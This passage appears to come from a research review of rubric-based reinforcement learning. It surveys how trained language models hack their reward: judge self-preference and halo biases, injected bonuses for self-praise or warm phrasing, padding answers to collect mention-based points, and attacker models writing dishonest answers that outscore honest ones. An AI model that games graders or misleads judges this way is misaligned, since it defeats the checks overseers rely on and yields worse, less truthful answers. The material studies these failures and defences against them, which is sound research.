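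Ding and colleagues' version without physicians' rubrics has a more specific weakness. It rewards a rubric when revised answers score higher on that same rubric. A criterion that asks for a closing summary is easy to meet once the policy has read it, so it could receive a higher reward than one that asks for correct dosing. This is an inference from the reward formula, and no experiment tested it.

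A criteria writer may learn to separate answers on the wrong features. DynamicRubric tested this by training its writer without the rankings. Average accuracy on six sets of preference comparisons fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for separation lowered it to 52.7%. Superficial criteria therefore did limited damage in a short training run. The invalid criteria in EvoRubric's audit are stronger evidence that a writer without a checker produces bad criteria.

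A criterion can also have the wrong sign. Ding and colleagues show a rubric used in training for a question about emergency signs in severe throat swelling. It subtracts 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor (noisy breathing from a narrowed airway) and 6 for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. An answer that did both would lose 13 points, while the positive criteria total 32. They prompt for roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, which may encourage such mistakes. Averaging over four rubrics reduces the effect of these mistakes but doesn't remove it.

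The writer and policy could also drift away from the true objective together. Suppose answers to the fever question differ mostly in how reassuring they are. The writer is rewarded for criteria about reassurance, the policy becomes more reassuring, and the writer then finds finer distinctions in reassurance. The scores would still separate the answers, so training would appear to be working.

Ding and colleagues warn that the criteria writer and the policy could drift together, especially when both start from the same model, but they don't measure this. They report that their writer without physicians' rubrics seemed to drift towards safety, a major theme of its medical training data. That version's losses outside HealthBench are consistent with joint drift, but the fixed physicians' rubrics caused similar losses. Demonstrating joint drift would require an outside judge throughout training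 and a matching run with a frozen writer, to see whether quality falls only when both roles learn.

### Do higher scores mean less hacking?

Higher benchmark scores are weak evidence of less reward hacking if the final evaluator has the same blind spots as the training judge.

| System | Judge in training | Final evaluator | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The judge, and HealthBench as the source of rubrics |
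| EvoRubric | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6, and people on 50 questions | No model family |
| DynamicRubric | A Qwen3 model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 is related to GPT-4, which ranked the anchor answers |
| RACE | Qwen3-1.7B | Reference answers and code tests | No judge |
| EvoRS | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | One evaluator is related to GPT-5.4, which revises the reward |

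EvoRubrics' HealthBench result is the least independent. RACE was tested on questions with known answers, so its results can't come from flattering a judge, but such tests reveal little about padding or self-praise in open-ended writing. EvoRubric separates training from testing best. Even there, 39% of the stored criteria were invalid by the end of the run without a meta-verifier, yet that run scored 43.1 on HealthBench, well above the 39.5 of the best baseline with a writer of the same size.

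*EvoRS* tests the inference directly by counting cases of hacking as well as measuring quality. It defined a list of hacking patterns before comparing the methods, and checked all outputs for them with the method hidden. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the quality scores are averages over the three evaluators.

| Reward | Writing quality | Hacking in writing | Role-play quality | Hacking in role-play |
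|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubrics for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's evolving criteria | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria from comparing pairs of answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

In the writing task, every method raised quality, but every method except EvoRS also raised the hacking rate. The rate was lower for the two methods that changed only their criteria than for those with fixed rubrics, but still higher than for the untrained model. In role-play, these two methods had a higher rate than the fixed-rubric methods. Hacking can therefore increase even when the benchmark score improves, and changing the criteria doesn't reliably reduce it. EvoRS reduced hacking in both tasks, but hacking was measured with a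 list of known patterns, so tricks not on the list weren't counted.

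## Judge errors that survive a change of criteria

Most of the systems described so far change the criteria but keep the same judge. Any error the judge makes regardless of the criterion is therefore shared across steps, and an optimiser can keep exploiting it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the CHERRL training environment, models the judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. The bias depends on the answer but not on the rubric, so replacing the rubric leaves it unchanged. This is an assumption, and real biases probably depend on the criterion to some extent. A confident tone may sway a verdict on "gives clear advice" more than one on "states the dose in millilitres". The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the bias stays the same under every rubric.

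### Biases that do not come from the criteria

Judges tend to favour answers that they wrote themselves, and this bias can persist even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often judges passed answers on criteria that the answers had failed. On the coding tests, eight of the 12 judges made this mistake significantly more often for their own code than for code from unrelated models. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often for its own code, but such mistakes were rare, as 97% of its verdicts were correct. On the instruction-following tests, only two judges showed a clear preference for their own answers.

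*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly reports that removing the rubric did not weaken the judges' preference for their own medical answers.

Self-preference probably does less harm in GRPO than these figures suggest, because one policy writes all the answers in a group and any overrating they share equally cancels out. The bias affects training only when some answers resemble the judge's writing more than others do. The policy then learns to imitate the judge.

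The halo effect, in which an overall impression of a text influences the scores for its separate traits, may also survive a change of criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring and found that, after allowing for real differences between essays, the correlation between a judge's scores on different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. If errors on different criteria were correlated at 0.26, averaging any number of criteria would still leave about a quarter of their variance. The figure is uncertain, because the correlation for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.59 depending on the calibration.

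### Training against a known bias

CHERRL deliberately adds a bias to the judge so that experimenters can watch a policy learn to exploit it. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer on its rubric, and another checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature. Answers with the feature get 0.5 added to their rubric score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The bonus is the same under every rubric, so the error it adds is entirely shared.

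The experimenters used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each run rewarded one of four features. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed set thresholds.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
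|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or reassuring phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm or reassuring phrases | None | – |
| HealthBench | A fixed format | None | – |

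In the six hacked runs, the total score kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. The policy was quick to exploit features that were already about as common in good answers as in poor ones. It took much longer to exploit self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. The experimenters suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in. They suspect that the features in the two unaffected runs were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

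Once hacking began, most of the features spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, perhaps because the model could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked. A smaller bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. When the feature was particular words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 and at step 133 with 0.3.

Hacking also lowered scores on separate tests. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The damage did not show on every test. On VerInstruct, the self-praise run scored about ten points lower than the run without a bonus on a strict instruction-following test, but higher on the judge-based Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5).

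These biases are cruder and probably larger than natural ones, and nobody rewrote the rubrics during training. But the policy learned to get the bonus even though the tasks came with many different rubrics. New criteria could have offset the bonus only by penalising the feature that triggered it, and somebody would have had to notice that feature first.

The experimenters built an agent to detect hacking from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores in the training logs. It compares early answers with late ones, then narrows down when the change began. The better of two versions detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps separately missed the hacking in three of them. Every run contained hacking, so the test did not measure false alarms.

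The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. One version mislabelled the self-praise bias on HealthBench as a formatting template and the bias towards warm phrases as wordiness. A criteria writer that made the same mistakes would penalise the wrong features.

### Natural errors under thousands of rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors that judges make without any added bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

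The gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge, so any difference between their scores came from the judges, not the criteria.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Suppose the judge begins to credit an answer to the fever question for naming the warning signs (4 points) and for explaining the dose (3 points), and the whole panel rejects the credit for the dose. The rate is then 3/7, or 43%.

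| Measure | GPT-4o mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model, best | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
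| HealthBench score of the medical model, step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can also rise because genuine improvements run out, so a rising rate does not prove that the number of undeserved credits is growing. The other measures strengthen the case. With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, and the HealthBench score fell by about a fifth of its earlier gain.

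The strong judge may have been more accurate than its exploitation rate suggests. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and scientific experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so it may have been right to give some of the credit that the panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

### The same failures under different criteria

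Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted all 53,447 undeserved credits by cause and found three types of failure:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some, such as a dose without the interval between doses.
- *Implicit content* (34.6%): the judge credits a statement that the answer never makes, because it seems to follow from the rest.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the answer covers the right topic, or a related idea, but not the required claim.

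The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share of each type was nearly the same for both. The shares also barely changed between domains or during training. The method exaggerates the similarity between domains, because GPT-5.4 was told to leave out the subject matter when describing each failure. That does not explain why two judges of such different quality failed in nearly the same proportions.

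Every prompt had its own rubric, and the exploitation rates come from test prompts that the policy had not trained on. The policy had therefore learned ways of writing that earn undeserved credit even on unfamiliar criteria, which is good evidence that varying the criteria does not by itself protect against a judge's errors. The dropout runs by Yang and colleagues also support this, since the gold judge still rejected many of the credits that the same weak judge had given.

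It is weaker evidence against rewriting the criteria in response to the policy. Each prompt kept the same rubric for all five passes through the data, and all the rubrics came from one collection, so they may share a style of wording. The errors also depend partly on that wording. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria, or requiring the answer to state a claim explicitly, might prevent many of these mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating the rubrics during training as a next step but did not test it.

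### A warning sign that needs no judge

They also propose a way to detect the problem without a panel, which they call the self-internalisation gap. The policy is given the rubric and writes ten answers to each test prompt. The experimenters then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, first without the rubric and then with it. The gap is the first average minus the second, so averages of −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it give a gap of −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

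Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, while the training score was still rising. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

Stopping on time raised the panel's score by less than two points out of 100 in the runs where this was calculated. The gap also measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect a fault in the rubric itself.

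### When the rubric is at fault

Misread criteria did not cause all of the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance, 2.91 in conciseness and 1.02 in overall quality. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

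The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including requested content. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of content criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of error and unwanted-content criteria satisfied from 51.6% to 49.6%. A longer answer satisfies more requests for content, but it also makes more claims that can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they did not test whether different weights would help.

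The comparison without rubrics also gave the judges criteria. Its instructions listed conciseness among five qualities and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims, which favours short answers. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

The stronger judge reduced this damage but did not prevent it. Overall quality fell in all four runs. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Rewriting the criteria can help more with this damage than with the judge's own errors, because a new rubric can add the missing penalties.

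### A stronger judge

Replacing the judge is the most direct reply to the objection, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results support it. But a better judge can also make hacking harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They then trained policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

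When the judges gave their scores without reasoning first, every policy was hacking its judge by the end. Larger judges delayed this and generally raised the peak gold score.

The gold judge wrote a rubric for each instruction, which raised the largest judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100. The policy trained with those rubrics still hacked its judge. This is close to a direct test of the objection, although the rubric for each instruction stayed the same during training.

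Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, and had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, earned ever higher gold scores, but this did not prove that their answers were getting better. The experimenters read the most successful policy's answers and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge too. It also won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

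A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict how policies trained with it would do under the gold judge. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an agreement score of 89.3 with the gold judge, slightly lower than the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, yet policies trained with these two judges had opposite results under the gold judge.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where the exploitation rate stayed flat for about 475 steps. The policies that misled it here improved slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, when their scores rose sharply. The two studies used different policies, prompts and scoring methods, so their step counts are not directly comparable. Still, a flat rate over a few hundred steps is only weak evidence that it would stay flat in a longer run.

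### Several judges

Judges from different developers might correct each other's errors. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in training in *Judging the Judges*. They kept the rubrics fixed and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of five judges. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending only on the judge.

Averaging two judges did not improve on the better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 0.296 and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to 0.338, while their average led to 0.307. The score rose to 0.347 when the system ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. It did this by giving each of those answers the group's average reward, so that their advantage was zero.

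The best result, 0.364, came from a different pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, with more weight given to the rating with higher confidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the same approach scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

The gain depends heavily on how much disagreement is allowed. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench questions, training without a filter gave a score of 0.314. Ignoring 5% of answers raised it to 0.330, but ignoring 2%, 9% or 14% lowered it to between 0.251 and 0.301. The filter also discards cases where one judge correctly identifies a danger that the other misses, and it cannot detect an error that both judges make.

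Judges often share such errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The effective number of independent judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For these nine judges, φ was 0.39, so the effective number was about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

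On 51 questions, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two related tests, the best single judge beat the panel.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, and at 0.24 on average between different models. Mixing models therefore removes some shared error, but far from all of it. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

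These correlations come from texts that nobody had optimised against the judges. The effective number would probably fall during training, because training favours errors that the judges share. Using a different judge at each step would have the same limit as averaging their scores.

### Correcting a known bias

A system can also penalise the feature that the judge overrates, without changing the judge. This works best when something other than the judge can measure the feature. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, answers grew to an average of 3,869 characters. A length penalty during training reduced the average to 1,815, and the score on the HealthBench subset rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the test cut off long answers.

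Rewriting the judge's instructions was less successful. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this several times for the gold judge, targeting the behaviour that misled it, but it still failed to detect that behaviour. The new instructions described the fault, but the same judge had to apply them to the same answers.

Dynalize, which writes penalties during training, avoids part of this difficulty because the preference model that overrates a habit does not determine whether the penalty applies. However, a language model still has to detect the habit first.

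## What model-written criteria omit or reward by mistake

Even a perfect judge gives full marks to a bad answer if no criterion covers what is wrong with it. Rewriting the rubric helps only if the new version is unlikely to have the same gap, since a gap that appears in every version is another shared error.

### Do new rubrics have the same gaps?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-written rubrics on the pairs of answers that Ding and colleagues later used as a test. It favoured difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. Annotators wrote the human rubrics from the instruction, without seeing the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the human preference on 57.8% of pairs when it used its own rubrics and on 84.9% with the human ones. Across seven judges, human rubrics raised agreement by 22 to 28 percentage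 points.

Generating more rubrics didn't improve accuracy. When the number sampled rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed near 57%. Accuracy should have risen if each new rubric tended to fill gaps in the others. But 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics, so the larger samples may have contained some of the missing criteria along with many irrelevant ones.

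One prompt asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate.

Changing how the model looks for criteria may work better than asking it again. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, generated rubrics for reviewing company documents and measured the share of the experts' criteria that the rubrics recovered. Producing more criteria with the same searches raised this share by at most 1.5 percentage points. Going through the contracts provision by provision raised it by 10 points, and following each person or company across documents raised it by 9.

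The full pools of 336 to 478 model-written criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average, but the 60 ranked highest by the method covered only 34.9%. A better choice of 60 could have matched the full pool's coverage. A rubric short enough to use in training may therefore omit some of the experts' criteria even when the model generated them. The test covered only four tasks, and the same model wrote the criteria and matched them to the experts'.

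Changing which model writes the criteria might also help. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that the rubrics one model generates are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those of other models.

### Tasks with no honest full answer

It is usually hard to tell whether a high-scoring answer exploits the rubric or is simply good. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 169 tasks that nobody can honestly complete. Each task provides a few documents and requires a conclusion that they don't support. An honest answer has to say so, and a rubric is flawed if it gives more credit to an answer that asserts the conclusion anyway.

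A model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and an honest baseline answer prepared in advance. Claude Opus 5 then checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the baseline.

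One task required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on outcomes in hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest baseline explained that the documents support no estimate and scored 36.

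On the 150 tasks used to compare eleven criteria writers, the attacker exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on the writer. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. The attacker never exploited rubrics built directly from the certificates on these 45 tasks, partly because the same certificates defined what counted as a violation.

A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers was exploited on 64% of the harder tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven writers did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make.

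They also had some models write several rubrics for the same task, which is close to a direct test of whether the gaps are shared. In the table, a mixed task is one where some of a model's rubrics were exploited and others weren't. The last column shows the expected number of mixed tasks if every rubric failed independently with the same probability.

| Criteria writer | Rubrics per task | Exploited on average | Mixed tasks | Expected if independent |
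|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 63% | 27 of 45 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 82% | 7 of 45 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 82% | 12 of 45 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 33% | 3 of 20 | 13 |

All four models had far fewer mixed tasks than if the rubrics had failed independently, so their rubrics tended to fail on the same tasks. But the failures weren't identical, especially for Opus 4.8, so writing a new rubric sometimes removes a gap. Some of the variation doesn't come from the rubric, because repeating the test with unchanged rubrics reversed 3 of 22 verdicts. Some of the consistency may come from the attacker, judge and certificates, which stayed the same.

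The gaps in different models' rubrics overlapped less. Rubrics written by DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 had the same outcome on 32 of the 45 harder tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

Telling the criteria writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploitation rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain, and all three rates stayed well above zero.

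### Why the measured rate depends on the verifier

All these rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers against the certificates. Qin and colleagues held fixed 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, the attack answers written by GPT-5.5 and their scores, and changed only the verifier. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as verifier, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack answer scored at least as high as the baseline on 44 of the 45 tasks, so the exploitation rate depended almost entirely on which answers the verifier flagged as violations.

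The verifiers' explanations suggest that they applied the certificates differently. Some verdicts emphasised whether the answer was honest overall, and others unmet requirements, wrong attributions or unsupported figures. Qin and colleagues did not establish which difference mattered, or which verifier was right. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the supposedly honest baselines, and each had a real fault, such as omitting a caution that its certificate required.

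The other two verifiers also flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged. The headline range of 8% to 26% comes from Opus 5, the most lenient of the three here, so a stricter verifier would probably raise these rates and might change how the criteria writers rank.

The attacks may also be harsher than training, because the attacker reads the rubric and is told to exploit it. On 18 of the harder tasks, Qin and colleagues instead had a model write five answers without seeing the rubric, and kept the one that scored highest on a rubric written by Opus. In the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the highest-scoring answer was never dishonest. So weak selection with an exploitable rubric can still favour honesty, but choosing among five samples reveals little about the effect of hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

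### Paying for mentions

A rubric can contain every relevant criterion and still reward bad answers if its formula combines the verdicts badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the drop in its medical model's score on criteria that physicians had agreed on to the weighted sum, because points for easy additions can offset a missed decision.

The paper measured this incentive before any training by making small edits to the model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four domains and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. One edit added a mention of a rubric item without discussing it. Another added correct, relevant material that no criterion required.

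The last column shows how training with the weighted sum changed a separate appropriateness score. This score measures whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the user, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
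| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

In medicine, deleting the answer's key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A policy could therefore omit the key advice, name one extra item, and score higher.

The paper attributes the large fall in medicine to both kinds of padding raising scores there. Many medical criteria only require the answer to mention something. The science criteria often require a derivation, so naming the topic does not raise the score, and only adding real material does. This explanation fits three of the domains but not writing, where unrequested material also raised scores substantially and appropriateness rose. The paper does not explain that result. The rubrics also differed between domains, with about 7.5 criteria per question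 in science and 27 to 32 elsewhere, so four domains are too few to isolate the cause.

Length alone does not explain the damage. Halving the response limit made the medical answers 42% shorter but barely changed the score on the physicians' criteria, at 27.1 compared with 26.0. A strong KL penalty raised that score to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning.

### Scoring criteria in groups

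The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. A model also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which states a condition under which the answer loses the group's points whatever else it contains.

Suppose a policy answering the fever question explains dosing (3 points of 10) correctly 90% of the time but names the warning signs (4 points) only 20% of the time. With a weighted sum, improving either rate by ten percentage points raises the expected score by a similar amount, 0.03 for dosing and 0.04 for warning signs. If the two form one 7-point group that scores only when both are met, and the verdicts are independent, the same improvement raises the expected score by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.014 for dosing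 and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063 for warning signs. Grouping therefore shifts the incentive towards the criterion the policy fails more often.

For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups, covering the emergency, the possible causes, the expected examinations and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't recommend urgent care or doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but omits the advice about eating and drinking therefore loses a quarter of all the points. All-or-nothing scoring makes the penalty for missing a questionable requirement much larger.

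ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and its score on the question-specific criteria from 32.1 to 35.0. One test prompt reads only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long answer. The ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

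Even with the improvement, the model remained well below its score of 54.1 before training. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material still raises the score, and the answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

Rewriting the criteria contributed little in medicine. Having the judge read the original list and give one overall mark did just as well (36.7). But in science, leaving the criteria unchanged recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

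Mahmoud and colleagues also found that judges without a rubric preferred an untrained medical model, and they suspected that the rubrics left out important faults. The ProRubric experiments show that the scoring formula alone can cause much of the damage.

Regenerating the criteria doesn't change the scoring formula. If every new rubric is a weighted sum of things to mention, the policy can keep earning points by mentioning as much as possible. Frequent changes could even strengthen this incentive, because a long answer is more likely than a short one to cover whatever the next rubric contains, though no experiment has tested this.

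New criteria can offset the problem. Adding one fixed criterion requiring answers to stay on topic and suit the user raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. But this criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so the gain may overstate the general benefit.

### Attacking a rubric before the policy does

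*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding exploits before training begins. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while badly failing the task, and states what is wrong with it. A verifier checks whether the answer gets full marks. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, then decides whether the fault is real and serious.

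If the attack succeeds, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the change catches the fault without excluding valid answers. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

In the paper's simplest example, the task is to name the capital of France, and the original rubric checks only whether the city is right. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location, so the same answer loses points. However, an answer with a false claim about the city's population might still pass.

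On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly by a model preferred the better answer 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. Having the attacker write out bad answers was important, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when it only described possible faults and to 72.8% when it wrote answers to satisfy the rubric without trying to make them bad. *Rubricon* (2026) is similar to this last variant. A model writes an answer to satisfy the rubric, a reviewer lists what is missing, and the valid omissions become new criteria.

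RubricArmor's gains levelled off after the first few rounds, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues interpret as convergence. The plateau could also mean the attacker could no longer come up with new attacks. The same model plays every role except the verifier, so the attacker and quality judge may share blind spots.

They then used GRPO to train three policies on 2,000 user queries. Each cell shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, then the average HealthBench-Hard score after the slash, both in per cent.

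| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 15.6 / 25.2 | 18.2 / 25.4 | 22.8 / 26.6 | 24.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 28.9 / 28.9 | 30.2 / 29.6 | 32.4 / 30.8 | 33.6 / 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 40.0 / 35.3 | 41.7 / 36.0 | 42.2 / 37.2 | 42.4 / 37.9 |

RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on three general benchmarks. Its lead on AlpacaEval shrank to 0.3 points for the policy that started with the highest score. GPT-4.1 judged all the tests, and the closely related GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers in training. The experiments measured quality only after training and didn't count cases of reward hacking. They show that repaired rubrics produce somewhat better policies, but not whether quality still peaks and then falls during training.

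### Repair before training or during it

Repairing a rubric in advance can prevent the policy from earning reward for an exploit. Repair during training has to wait until the exploit appears, as Dynalize did with the "Okay" openings, and that delay can be harmful. In the medical training with a weighted sum, most of the damage came so early that a slow criteria writer would have detected the padding too late to prevent it.

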